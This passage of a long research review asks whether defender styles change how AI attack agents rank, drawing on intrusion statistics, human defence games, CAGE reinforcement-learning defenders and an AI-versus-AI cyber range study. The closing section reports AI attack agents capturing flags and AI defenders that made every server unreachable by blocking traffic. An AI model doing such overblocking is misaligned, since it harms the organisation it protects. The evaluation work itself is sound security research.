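The 18 undiscovered intrusions distort the figures further. The average dwell time over the 82 discoveries is 13 days. If the hunters had also found ten of those 18, each of which had lasted a year, the average would have risen to 51 days. The defence would look worse, although the companies would have caught more intruders. So when Mandiant reports longer dwell times and more internal discoveries in the same year, better detection of old intrusions could be part of the reason. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, writes that the rise in dwell time probably reflects attackers' growing sophistication, especially at evading defences.

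Figures from an incident-response company have two more gaps. Mandiant sees only the intrusions it investigates, so its figures leave out those that companies handle on their own. The evidence may also have expired. Kutscher describes intrusions lasting nearly 400 days that involved BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access, but many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. Once the early logs are gone, investigators can't establish how the attackers got in or whether a defender with a different style would have caught the first traces.

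The ransomware column shows that an attacker's goal affects who discovers the intrusion and when, whatever the defenders' style. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, while an espionage group has every reason to stay hidden. A comparison of AI attack agents would have to give them all the same goal, or differences between goals would look like differences in stealth.

### Which steps show in which records

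The freight company example followed a single intrusion. The ATT&CK catalogue allows a more general account because it links techniques to the kinds of record that can reveal them. The main tactics divide roughly by where the activity takes place.

| What the attacker is doing | ATT&CK tactics | Host records | Network records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running programs, surviving a restart, gaining more rights | Execution, persistence, privilege escalation | Most of the traces | Few |
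| Stealing passwords | Credential access | Usually most of the traces | Some, if the attempts cross the network |
| Exploring and moving between machines | Discovery, lateral movement | Commands and logins | Unusual connections |
| Taking orders from outside, copying data out | Command and control, exfiltration | The program responsible | Most of the traces |

A host-focused analyst should therefore have an advantage against an agent that does most of its work on a few machines, and a network-focused analyst against one that often moves between machines or communicates steadily with an outside server. This is only a tendency, because many techniques leave both host and network traces and a complete intrusion normally uses several tactics. An agent that leaves only one kind of trace for its whole run should be rare.

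The records available also depend on the machine. According to Mandiant, several important kinds of equipment can't run ordinary endpoint software, including routers, remote-access gateways and hypervisors, the systems that run many virtual machines on one physical computer. When an attacker works on one of these, a technique that normally leaves host records may leave none that the defenders collect. Mandiant advises organisations to analyse this equipment's network traffic and send its logs to central storage. It also found that long-term intruders tend to use valid logins and built-in tools instead of custom malware, which makes their activity resemble an administrator's.

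The number of traces in each source, n(s) in the model, thus depends on both the agent and the network. The same agent could favour host-focused analysts on one network and network-focused analysts on another where half the machines have no endpoint software. A trial on a single network can't separate the agent's effect from the network's.

### Trait, role, tools or workload

A defender style is consistent by definition, but analysts can be consistent for different reasons. A hunter may be curious by temperament, or her employer may pay her to hunt. If style is a personal trait, the same analyst should behave alike in different jobs, and two analysts in the same job should behave differently.

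Much of the field evidence suggests that a defender's style depends more on the job than on the person. In the teams Maxam and Davis studied, the lead assigned people to alerts or to manual searching, so an analyst could switch between them from one mission to the next. One of the two organisations had a detailed checklist, while the other let its team leads adapt the procedure, which one interviewee estimated they did 25% to 50% of the time. Another interviewee said that less experienced members followed the process more closely, mainly because they didn't know what else to do. If that is right, a hunter's style changes as she learns, and any comparison of procedural hunters with intuitive ones is partly a comparison of novices with experts.

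Tools and data limit analysts' choices too. Half of the hunters in Badva and colleagues' study complained of incomplete or poor data. One expected 30 days of logs and found seven. The head of a SOC said the team couldn't retrieve recordings of network traffic and had to rely on what the logs contained. Hill's interviewees named poor visibility of clients' systems more often than any other difficulty with the networks they search. One stressed that a client's systems can determine which procedure a hunter uses.

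Staffing has a similar effect. In the 2024 edition of its yearly survey, SANS, a US security training organisation, found that available staff influenced the choice of hunting method at 47% of organisations, up from 21% in 2023. In the next edition, SANS (2025) found that 61% of respondents cited a shortage of skilled staff. The share of organisations with a formally defined hunting method fell from 51% in 2024 to 46%, while the share that changed their methods as needed rose from 35% to 45%. SANS (2026) scheduled the presentation of its next survey for 23 September 2026, so newer figures may replace these. Respondents describe their organisations, so the surveys can't show how two analysts on one team differ.

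Hunters' other duties also discourage experimentation. Hill cites an earlier SANS report in which 76% of hunters had responsibilities besides hunting. One of Badva and colleagues' hunters said that organisations discourage experimentation when they don't leave time for it.

There is some evidence that the way hunters work is partly personal. Badva and colleagues list a hunter's skills and experience among the influences on the choice of approach, alongside resources, data and the employer's requirements. Hill found that hunters assemble and customise tools to suit their own way of hunting, and that some build their own. Their motivations ranged from advancing a career to protecting people, and Hill expects motivation to influence how hunters work. But her interviewees worked for different employers with different clients, so differences between them could come from the hunters themselves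 or from their work circumstances.

None of these studies followed the same analysts through two different jobs or gave a group of analysts identical tools and workloads. The idea that style is partly personal is therefore plausible but untested, while the effects of role, tools and staffing are well documented in analysts' own accounts. Until someone runs such a study, it seems safest to assume that most of the difference in style between two working defenders comes from their circumstances.

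A style that comes from an analyst's working conditions may not carry over to an intrusion trial. Suppose a trial recruits ten hunters and ten responders and gives them all the same screens, the same alerts and an hour with nothing else to do. If their styles came from their jobs, the two groups may now behave alike, and the AI attack agents would then rank the same against both. The organisers could easily conclude that style doesn't affect the ranking, when their setup had removed the difference in style. The source of the style matters less to a company choosing which agent to worry about. If its rota makes every analyst alert-driven, the ranking against alert-driven defenders is the relevant one, even after the staff change.

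### What a valid measure of style would need

A measure of style has to come from logs of behaviour. These logs have to show what prompted each search, which records the analyst opened first and for how long, and who wrote each alert rule and when. The rule's author and date are needed so that a hunter investigating her own new rule isn't counted as a responder.

Every analyst needs equal access to network and host records, or the results will reflect differences in software as well as style. Workloads must also be comparable, and ideally each analyst would work through both a quiet period and a busy one. If an analyst stops running unprompted searches whenever the queue fills, she is a hunter only on quiet days, and the researchers need to know which kind of day the trial will resemble.

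Researchers should also measure style before defenders face the attack agents, using the same standard cases for every defender. If they calculate it from the trial, the attacker will influence the measure. Almost any defender will look alert-driven against an agent that sets off forty alerts, and anyone who finds an agent that sets off none will look like a hunter. The style scores would then differ between agents even if no defender had a style, and a statistical analysis could mistake this for an interaction between style and attacker.

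Maxam and Davis reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, and Badva and colleagues 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In both studies, two researchers reading the same transcripts labelled them similarly, but it would take a separate test to show whether the analysts would behave the same way next month.

To test that, researchers can measure each analyst several times and ask how much of the difference between analysts' scores is lasting. Suppose analysts' long-run shares of unprompted searches vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, while any one analyst's share varies from session to session with a standard deviation of 20 points. The reliability of an average over k sessions is

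reliability = 10² / (10² + 20²/k)

which is 0.2 for a single session, 0.5 for four and 0.8 for sixteen. With these invented figures, classifying people after one afternoon would mostly record the luck of that afternoon. High reliability would still not prove a trait if each analyst had the same role and the same tools at every session, because the job itself would keep the scores steady. Some of the sessions would have to change the tools or the assignment.

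Researchers need a separate measure of skill, but the field hasn't agreed on one. Six of Maxam and Davis's 11 interviewees thought certificates were a poor guide to a hunter's expertise. Five were generally positive about experience as a guide, but four had doubts, and one of the five added that some people who had done a hundred missions had little aptitude. Testing analysts on recorded intrusions with known answers would avoid relying on credentials. The test would need a balance of network and host traces, because a network-focused expert would look like a beginner on one made mostly of host records.

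## Laboratory experiments with human defenders and different attackers

In field studies, it is hard to separate an analyst's style from her tools, workload and employer. In a laboratory, researchers can give every defender the same screen and network, and randomly assign each one an attacker. But the defenders in these experiments are usually inexperienced, and the networks are tiny.

### The Interactive Defense Game

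In *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*, Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023) had 120 people defend a simulated network in a web browser. The player in their Interactive Defense Game is an analyst at a fictitious manufacturer, whose four computers and three servers are spread over three sections of the network. The attacker enters through a staff computer and works towards the operational server, where it can steal information and disrupt production.

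A game lasts 25 steps. At each step the player sees a table showing the last activity the system detected on each machine and how far the attacker is known to have compromised it. The player then chooses one of four actions. Monitor checks the whole network, Analyze examines one machine, Remove deletes malicious programs from a machine, and Restore rebuilds a machine from a backup. The player loses points for each machine on which the attacker gains administrator rights. The table doesn't show everything the attacker does, so the player has to work out where it will go next.

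The scenario and its two attackers come from CAGE, a public challenge for software defenders (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024, *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game*). Both attackers follow fixed rules. Beeline has the route to the operational server built in and goes straight there. Meander starts without a map and tries to gain administrator rights on every machine in one section of the network before moving to the next.

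Prebot and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Only 12 of the 120 had more than five years' experience in network operations and security and at least a master's degree in a related field. Each player passed a quiz on the instructions, played two ten-step practice games, and played seven full games against one attacker, assigned at random. Beeline and Meander behave almost identically for the first ten steps, so the practice games did not help players tell them apart. The reported statistics imply that the main analysis covered 119 people, 66 against Beeline and 53 against Meander.

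The game records losses as negative scores, so the averages were −56.12 against Beeline and −34.76 against Meander. The table shows these averages as points lost.

| Average per game | Beeline | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost by the players | 56.12 | 34.76 |
| Points lost by a defender who does nothing | 160 | 100 |
| Players' loss as a share of that | 35% | 35% |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.94 | 0.49 |
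| Steps taken to recover the server | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Beeline did more damage on all three measures that Prebot and colleagues tested. The gap in points was about half a standard deviation, and a gap that large would appear by chance in about four of every 1,000 such experiments if the attackers were equally damaging. The third row, which is calculated from their figures, shows that players on average prevented about 65% of the possible damage whichever attacker they faced. They lost more points to Beeline because it does more damage when nobody resists.

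### Learning to stop Beeline

Over the seven games, players lost fewer points and had fewer disruptions against Beeline, but they did not improve significantly against Meander. The interaction between attacker and game number was significant for points (p = 0.005) and disruptions (p < 0.001). Recovery time did not improve significantly, so the players seem to have learned to block Beeline before it reached the server rather than to repair the server faster.

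Prebot and colleagues think Beeline was easier to learn because it takes a short, consistent route that players can predict. They also acknowledge that Beeline may have left more room for improvement. By the end, the players facing it had only caught up with those facing Meander.

The order of the two attackers therefore depends on how much practice the defenders have had and on how the researchers measure damage. In points, Beeline starts as the more dangerous attacker and ends about level with Meander. As a share of the damage each could have done, the two are equal on average over the seven games. Only the losses to Beeline fall over those games, so by this measure it must start above Meander and finish below. The two measures can order the attackers differently because the share divides each attacker's losses by a different number. Applying the same strictly increasing change of scale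 to both would preserve their order. A company counting its damage would want the points, but the share is more useful for judging whether a group of defenders copes better with one attacker than with the other.

Each player faced only one attacker, so nobody knows whether those who had learned Beeline's route would have done better or worse against Meander than a beginner. The experience of the federal agency whose defenders were used to their own red teams suggests that these players might have done worse. Any trial in which defenders face several attack agents in turn has to separate the effects of practice from those of defender style.

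Learning can produce these results even when defenders don't differ in style. Du and colleagues compared the same players with simulated defenders that remember past situations and favour the actions that turned out best. All 40 simulated defenders in each condition used the same learning rule. They too lost more to Beeline at first and then improved, although they played 2,000 games instead of seven. The study compared only averages, so it can't show whether the model predicts what any individual player will do.

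### Reactive, proactive and passive play

Prebot and colleagues sorted the players' actions into three strategies, which come closer to defender styles than the scores do. Reactive actions repair damage, such as by recovering a compromised machine or the operational server. Proactive actions prevent damage by blocking a first attempt to disrupt the server, keeping a machine from being compromised, or repeating an action that has worked. Monitor and Analyze count as passive because they don't change the state of the network. These rules classified 91% of all actions.

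| Share of actions | Against Beeline | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 48% | 45% |
| Reactive | 27% | 26% |
| Proactive | 19% | 15% |

The shares of the three strategies did not differ significantly between the attackers. Over the seven games, players became less reactive and more proactive. The proactive share rose faster against Beeline, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.045, not corrected for testing three strategies).

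More proactive players tended to lose fewer points. Prebot and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares players' rankings on two measures and runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). Scores were negative, so a higher score meant fewer points lost. A player's score had a correlation of 0.66 with the proactive share and −0.45 with the passive share. It had no significant correlation with the reactive share.

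The correlation of 0.66 is partly circular. An action that prevents a compromise counts as proactive, and preventing compromises also improves a player's score. A player who cleans a machine because she expects an attack there counts as proactive only if she guesses right, so two players who act early equally often can get different style scores if one guesses better. The proactive share therefore reflects skill as well as style, and the correlation partly shows that people who blocked more attacks lost fewer points.

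The passive share doesn't have this problem, since the player's choice of button determines it, but it is mechanically linked to the score. A player gets 25 actions per game, so each one used for looking leaves one fewer for blocking or repairing.

The three strategies also don't match the distinction between threat hunters and alert-driven responders. The game would count most of a hunter's searching as passive, while a responder who removes a program right after the first warning could count as proactive if that stops the attacker from getting further. So the advantage of proactive play in this game is weak evidence about whether hunters outperform responders.

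Players with more of a security background tended to do somewhat worse. The correlation between background and score was −0.27, where a lower score means a larger loss. These players also used Analyze more (a correlation of 0.23), and Prebot and colleagues suggest that they focused on it too much. Experienced analysts may be used to confirming a problem before they delete anything, which uses up a turn in the game but prevents serious mistakes at work. Both correlations are weak, and the paper does not explore them further.

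The attacker may also have influenced how people played. In steps 11 to 25, after the attackers' routes diverge, players facing Beeline monitored more and those facing Meander removed more. The reported tests seem to overstate the evidence for this difference, because they have about 1,000 degrees of freedom for 119 people, which suggests that the analysis treated repeated actions by one person as independent. Over whole games, the type of attacker had no significant effect on the use of any action. Still, players were assigned to attackers at random, so a real difference in late play would have to come from the attackers. A researcher who inferred style from steps 11 to 25 would then mistake the attackers' effect for a difference between defenders.

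### One attacker per player

Each player faced only one attacker, so the experiment can't show whether a player's style worked better against one than the other. For example, a player who loses 20 points a game to Beeline, when the average loss is 56, may be good against any attacker, or her style may work against a direct attacker and fail against a wandering one. The four-part split of scores combines her own effect and her interaction with Beeline in a single number, and only a result against Meander could separate them.

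Researchers can still study groups this way if they measure style before the game. They could then compare one style's advantage over another between people who faced Beeline and people who faced Meander. Randomly assigning people to attackers would make the comparison fair. Prebot and colleagues instead derived the strategies from the games and pooled both groups of players to calculate the correlations.

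A player's security background doesn't depend on how they played. The researchers published their data, so anyone could check whether a background in security hurt players more against one attacker than the other. The answer would be rough, since there were only 12 highly experienced players, or about six per attacker.

### Attackers that adapt

Real attackers can respond to what the defender does. *Security under Uncertainty* (Moisan and Gonzalez, 2017) compared fixed attackers with an adaptive one in a much simpler game, using 927 American participants from Mechanical Turk. In each of 100 rounds, the defender chooses whether to watch a network and the attacker chooses whether to attack it. If the defender is watching, an attack still succeeds 35% of the time, and she loses 10 points. The other 65% of the time she gains 10, so watching during an attack is worth 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 10 = 3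 points on average.

| Defender's average points | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | 3 | −2 |
| Not watching | −10 | 0 |

Each participant started with 200 points and faced one of three attackers. Random attacked in half of the rounds, on average. Minimax attacked with probability 2/15, which gives the defender the same expected score per round whether she watches (3 × 2/15 − 2 × 13/15 ≈ −1.33 points) or not (−10 × 2/15 ≈ −1.33 points). Adaptive used the defender's past choices to estimate her next move and chose its best reply.

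| Attacker | Best expected final score | Participants' average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| Random | 250 | 156 | 94 |
| Adaptive | 396 | 132 | 264 |

Participants scored the fewest points against Minimax, but they did as well against it as anyone could expect to. They scored more against Adaptive but fell furthest short of the best possible result, because a defender who understood Adaptive could have exploited its predictions. As with Beeline and Meander, the ranking of the attackers changes when scores are compared with the best possible result against each one.

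Moisan and Gonzalez also varied what participants knew. One group saw a fixed payoff of 3 for watching during an attack, another saw the odds, and a third knew that the outcome was uncertain but not the odds. The fixed-payoff group averaged 163 points against Adaptive and 159 against Random, a difference well within chance. The group that didn't know the odds averaged 107 against Adaptive and about 140 against Random, though the second figure was calculated from the published totals. What participants knew made no significant difference against Random or Minimax.

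This large experiment with random assignment found an interaction between attacker and defender, in which whether Adaptive is harder than Random depends on what the defender knows. The effect is small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in final scores, and the experiment varied defenders' information, not their style. The participants also did not think of themselves as defending a network, since the screen called the attacker "opponent" and labelled the choices A and B. Each participant faced only one attacker.

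In *A Cyber-War Between Bots*, Du, Prebot and colleagues (2023) proposed attackers that use a cognitive model to adapt and learn from experience as people do, and concluded that these attackers are more challenging for defenders than deterministic ones. Their defenders were programs, so this result doesn't show whether people would also find the learning attackers harder to defend against. Moisan and Gonzalez's results suggest that the answer might depend on how much those people knew about the attacker's payoffs.

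### People and programs against the same attacker

*Bounded Reasoning* reverses the design of the Interactive Defense Game by comparing several kinds of defender against a single attacker. Its network has six nodes, each holding some data. In each round, the defender protects one node and the attacker attacks one, compromising it unless the defender chose the same node. The score is the proportion of all data that stays safe, averaged over 40 rounds.

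The attacker was a deep Q-network, a program that learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward in each situation. It chose at random 90% of the time at first and 5% of the time by the end. Eighty Mechanical Turk workers employed in software and IT services played against it, 40 in each of two versions of the game. Both versions showed the payoffs and each round's result. One also used a model of the attacker to forecast how likely an attack was to spread along each link, and showed these forecasts to the players. Two programs also played as defenders, one of which used the forecasts.

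People who saw the forecasts protected 85.9% of the data, only slightly more than the 85.3% protected by those who did not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. With 40 people in each group, the study was likely to detect only differences of about 0.63 standard deviations or more, and the observed difference was 0.22. Workers had also chosen which version to play, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

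The score leaves little room for defenders to differ. If an attacker picked nodes at random, a defender who protected nothing would keep 83.3% of the data safe on average, because the attacker takes only one of six nodes per round. Protecting a random node each round would raise that to 86.1%. The participants' averages are close to 86.1%, but this doesn't mean they were only guessing, because their opponent became much less random as the game went on.

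The order of the defenders changed during the game.

| Rounds | Attacker's random choices | Defenders with the higher average protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 66% | Both groups of people |
| 11–20 | 32% | Both programs |
| 21–30 | 16% | Both groups of people |
| 31–40 | 8% | Both groups of people |

The attacker behaved so differently in each stage that it resembled four different opponents, and the human and program defenders swapped places in the ranking twice. The defenders were also learning, so these changes can't be attributed to the attacker alone. The researchers describe the ranking without testing it, because the spread of results overlaps at every stage and a person isn't comparable to a repeated run of a program. Even a proven reversal would only concern the ranking of defenders, because an experiment with one attacker can't show whether two attackers would swap places.

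In the strongest result, people who had successfully protected a node chose it again in the next round 36% of the time with the forecasts and 27% without them. After a failure, they returned to the same node only 13% and 8% of the time, compared with one time in six if they had chosen at random. The programs showed no comparable pattern. The researchers interpret people's behavior as consistent with prospect theory, in which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, but acknowledge that a simple rule of staying after a win and moving after a loss would predict the same thing.

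A habit like this could affect the ranking of attackers. Suppose one attacker follows each successful attack by attacking the node the defender has just protected, and another always picks its next node at random. If the participants kept their habit, they would block the first attacker's follow-up only 8% to 13% of the time, and the second's about 17%. A defender who chose at random would block both equally often. The gap between the attackers would then depend on the defender's style, which is a style-by-attacker interaction, but nobody ran this comparison.

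### From online players to professional defenders

The Interactive Defense Game leaves out much of what makes security work difficult. Du and colleagues' simulator can include ordinary users whose activity appears alongside the attacker's, but the games with human players had none, so every suspicious sign came from the attacker. Players never had to decide whether an odd login was an administrator working late. They also knew that an attack was under way and had unlimited time for each step.

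The game also left little room for defender styles to appear. All the detected activity was in one table, so players couldn't search records that had raised no alert or choose between network traffic and host logs. The closest the game came to a choice of style was between Monitor and Analyze, which is a little like choosing between a broad search and a close look at one machine. Most players had no habits from working as defenders.

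Professionals could probably also learn to anticipate an attacker that follows a fixed route, so a ranking of attackers may depend on which ones the defenders have faced before. But professionals would seldom get seven attempts at the same intrusion within an hour, as these players did, and they would learn less from an AI attack agent that varied its route. The negative correlation between background and score probably applies less well to professionals, because it may arise from the game's rule that checking wastes a turn.

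*Bounded Reasoning* proposes repeating its experiment with randomly assigned SOC analysts or cyber-range trainees. It estimates that a comparison of two groups would need about 175 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting an interaction of the same size between two defender styles and two attackers, with each person facing one attacker, would take about four times as many people in total, or about 1,400.

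## Simulated attackers against trained software defenders

Few researchers could recruit 1,400 people to look for one interaction, but software defenders can play thousands of games, and researchers can test the same defender against several attackers under identical conditions. Much of this work uses the CAGE challenges (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation), the public contests that supplied Beeline and Meander for the Interactive Defense Game. The organisers provide a simulated network and scripted attackers, and entrants submit a program to defend the network. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two challenges used a small business network and the third used a network of drones. All of them run on the simulator CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym).

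Most of these defenders are trained by reinforcement learning. The program plays many practice games, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to better scores more likely. This produces a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation the program can observe. The policy is the closest thing a program has to a defender style, and it depends on which attackers the program trained against. It also determines how well the program plays, so style and skill are harder to separate here than in the trace-overlap model.

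In the four-part split of scores, the leftover in each cell contains luck as well as interaction, and averaging over repeated games reduces the luck. If scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 60 points, an average over 1,000 games has a standard error of about two points, so a leftover of 20 points is very unlikely to be luck.

### Defenders built from specialists

In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Foley, Hicks and colleagues describe the program that won the first challenge. They trained one specialist only against Beeline and another only against Meander, then trained a controller to choose which specialist acts at each turn. The network had 13 machines in three sections. A defender lost points for each machine it rebuilt, each machine on which the attacker had administrator rights, and each disruption of the operational server.

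| Average points lost | Against Beeline | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Beeline specialist | 10.80 | 61.05 |
| Meander specialist | 38.52 | 7.06 |
| Controller | 11.01 | 5.84 |
| Always the matching specialist | 10.70 | 6.12 |
| Specialist chosen at random | 41.68 | 33.52 |

Meander did far more damage than Beeline to the Beeline specialist and far less to the Meander specialist. No change of scale can remove this reversal in the attackers' ranking. The interaction between attacker and defender accounts for about 86% of the variation among the four specialist scores.

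The results also show roughly how much scores vary by chance. A program that always uses the matching specialist plays exactly like the Meander specialist against Meander, yet one lost 6.12 points and the other 7.06, a difference due only to chance. The controller's lead of 1.2 points over the Meander specialist is therefore weak evidence that combining specialists beats using the right one. The reversal is far too large to be explained by chance variation of this size.

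*Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) describes Multi-Ensemble, a program in which many trained policies vote on each action. It took second place in the second challenge. The team also tested its defenders against RandomMeander, an attacker that none had met in training. RandomMeander is the team's variant of Meander, which won't attack a machine again once it has broken in, even if the defender has since removed it. RandomMeander will attack such machines again, but it also wastes turns attacking machines it still controls.

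| Average points lost in 100 turns | Beeline | Meander | RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 1,134 | 972 | 794 |
| Rebuilds machines by a fixed rule | 184 | 193 | 175 |
| Multi-Ensemble | 11.5 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| Transfer Learning | 19.8 | 18.2 | 24.7 |
| HPPO | 17.7 | 57.9 | 42.1 |

Transfer Learning is a single policy trained on a series of different setups. HPPO uses one policy to choose an action and another to choose the machine.

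The three attackers rank in a different order against each of the five defenders. RandomMeander is inefficient, so it does the least harm against a defender that does nothing, but it does the most harm against two of the three trained defenders. Wolk and colleagues think this is partly because it takes paths those defenders had not seen. They also attribute Transfer Learning's good results against Meander to the large share of its training spent on that attacker.

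Some of these rankings depend on small gaps. Only 1.6 points separate Beeline from Meander for Transfer Learning, and Wolk and colleagues report that their results varied a lot with the random seed, the number that determines a program's chance events. HPPO's 16-point gap between Meander and RandomMeander is harder to dismiss as chance, and it is in the opposite direction from Multi-Ensemble's seven-point gap. The RandomMeander column is the most relevant to a trial of AI attack agents, since human defenders would probably be facing most of the agents for the first time.

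### Generalists and unfamiliar attackers

In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) found a case in which training a defender against only one attacker did not produce the best defense against that attacker. Their defenders received the network as a graph, with machines as points and communication between them as lines, whereas earlier programs had received a fixed list of machines. They trained a generalist against Beeline or Meander, chosen with equal probability in each practice game, and specialists against one attacker each. They then tested every defender against both attackers.

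The Meander specialist did slightly worse against Meander than the generalist did. All the models trained for 100,000 games, so the specialist should have had about twice as much practice against Meander. King and colleagues suggest that the generalist's broader policy was stronger than the one the specialist had settled on. If so, practice against Beeline taught the generalist something also useful against Meander, and specialising doesn't always improve a defender's results against one attacker at the expense of another.

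They also slowed both attackers by giving them a 50% chance of doing nothing each turn. Their own defender lost half as many points to the slow Beeline, and the slow Meander was no more dangerous to it than the normal one. But the program that had won the second challenge, which uses a fixed rule to choose between a Beeline specialist and a Meander specialist, chose the Beeline specialist against the slow Meander. In the worst case its score fell by 1,982%, meaning it lost about 21 times as many points as usual. The specialists had not changed, so the failure came from the rule for choosing between them.

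### The CAGE 4 audit

The fourth challenge, CAGE 4, is larger. Five software agents defend separate parts of a network whose layout changes from game to game, and each game lasts 500 steps. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audited the challenge using the two defenders that other researchers most often use as baselines. These are KEEP, the graph-based defender that King and colleagues entered, and H-MARL, from *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024).

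Each defender played 100 games against the stock attacker, which the organisers supply, and 100 against Wrecker, an attacker the auditors designed. Both attackers choose from the same actions according to fixed probabilities. Wrecker takes control of machines faster, returns more often to machines it already controls, and spends more of its turns disrupting services.

| Average points lost per game | Stock attacker | Wrecker |
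|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 187.32 | 1,115.65 |
| H-MARL | 136.43 | 842.76 |
| Gap between them | 50.89 | 272.89 |
| KEEP's loss divided by H-MARL's | 1.37 | 1.32 |

The gap between the defenders grows from 51 points to 273 against Wrecker, an interaction that nearly disappears if we compare ratios instead. Neither the attackers' ranking nor the defenders' ranking changes, because both defenders lose far more to Wrecker and H-MARL does better against both attackers. Averaging repeated runs of the same tests gives gaps of 56 and 260 points, ratios of 1.41 and 1.29, and the same rankings.

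The steady ratio depends on how the challenge counts damage. The simulator deducts one point each time a defender orders a machine rebuilt, a penalty that Rice and colleagues found missing from the challenge's published reward tables. Against the stock attacker, KEEP orders about 77 rebuilds per game and H-MARL about 37, which accounts for 40 of the 51 points between them. Without the penalty, the gap between the defenders grows from about 11 points against the stock attacker to 240 against the other, and the ratio grows from 1.11 to 1.30. KEEP's readiness to rebuild is a difference of style in the ordinary sense, and penalizing it changes how large the interaction looks but not the order of the two attackers.

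With only two attackers, though, there was little chance of a reversal. The auditors also ran KEEP against eight other attackers, and it lost between 99 and 206 points a game. They did not run H-MARL against those eight, and the two defenders might rank them differently. *Trident* (2026) reports a change in order: a trained attacker did more damage than the stock one to three CAGE 4 defenders, but only a third as much as the stock one to a fourth.

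### How much a single game shows

KEEP picks each action at random, according to probabilities given by its policy. When Rice and colleagues made it always take its most probable action, its average loss against the stock attacker rose from 187 to 552 points.

The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random events in the network but not the defender's own choices, so running the same test twice gives different scores. To measure the effect, the auditors ran KEEP four times through the same 100 scenarios with different random choices. Scores for the same scenario had a standard deviation of 59.39 points. The differences between scenarios had a standard deviation of only 21.03 points. The share of the variation in single-game scores that came from KEEP's choices was therefore

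59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%

The 95% interval runs from 71.6% to 99.8%, and the share falls to 72% without the five most variable scenarios. The share includes both each choice and its consequences. If KEEP rebuilds a different machine at step 20, the attacker finds a different network at step 21, and the rest of the game changes.

A single game is therefore weak evidence of how good a defender is. If scores followed a bell curve, H-MARL would beat KEEP in only about three out of four pairs of single games against the stock attacker, although it is clearly better on average. Each defender would need about 22 games for the 51-point gap to reach three standard errors. Measuring an interaction takes more games than measuring a single gap, especially here, because KEEP's scores in the same scenario varied more than five times as much against Wrecker as against the stock attacker.

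Even 100 games may not separate close competitors. Two runs of the same KEEP program on the same 100 scenarios differed by up to 14.9 points, while only 4.65 points separated first and second place in the original contest. In an intrusion trial with one run per pairing, a defender who did unexpectedly well against one agent might have a style that works well against that agent or might have been lucky, and it would be impossible to tell which from the scores.

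Claims about how training shapes a defender's style need repeated training as well as repeated games, because chance affects each training run. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with three different seeds, using a partly corrected version of its published training program. The three defenders lost 190, 219 and 317 points per game against the stock attacker. That 127-point range is more than twice the gap between KEEP and H-MARL. It also weakens the evidence from the Meander specialist, whose slight disadvantage might disappear or reverse if researchers trained several specialists and several generalists.

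### What the simulator leaves out

The networks are small and simplified, and even those in CAGE 4 have only 32 to 128 machines. As in the Interactive Defense Game, the defender can't choose between network traffic and host records, so these experiments can't compare those two styles. Here, a defender's style is a policy that fits some attackers better than others.

Errors in the software also affect the scores. *CybORG++* (2024) lists faults in the second challenge, including defensive actions that did not work as intended and break-ins on some machines that often did not appear in the defender's observations. In CAGE 4, the simulator ignores an order to an agent that is still busy, but it still applies the penalty if the order was a rebuild. KEEP and H-MARL both avoid this by waiting until the agent is free. When Rice and colleagues switched off that precaution in both defenders, H-MARL's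 lead over KEEP fell from 51 points to 4.5.

The scripted attackers follow fixed rules or probabilities. The score measures damage rather than detection, so it doesn't show which attacker would stay hidden longest. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* tests a stealthier version of the stock attacker, whose network scans defenders detect 25% of the time instead of 75%. This version was less of a threat because each quiet scan takes three steps instead of one, which leaves less time for attacks.

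None of these experiments includes a human defender. Rice and colleagues built their measuring tools to study what a human supervisor adds to a software defender, but in their results so far, a scripted rule stands in for the supervisor.

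## AI attack agents against AI defenders in cyber ranges

The CAGE attackers choose from a short list of moves in a simulated network, whereas a language model with tools can run commands on real machines. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) puts an AI attack agent and an AI defender into the same cyber range and runs them at the same time. Six of the nine researchers are from Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that builds such agents commercially, and the other three are from CYBER RANGES, which supplied two of the test networks.

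### Adding a defender to the range

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges without defenders have become too easy for current models. Their attack agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had success rates of 41% to 100% on the undefended networks.

The tests used two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, in hour-long sessions. The attacker had to collect flags hidden on the machines. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that Alias Robotics developed for organisations that can't send their security data to an outside provider.

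| Defence | Flags taken, 6 machines | Flags taken, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one important machine | 4 | 18 to 21, depending on the machine |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 | 0 |

The two defender models got the same results in every arrangement except one, where they differed by a single flag. But the zeros on the larger network came from defenders that blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. At a real company, this defense would itself have taken the services down.

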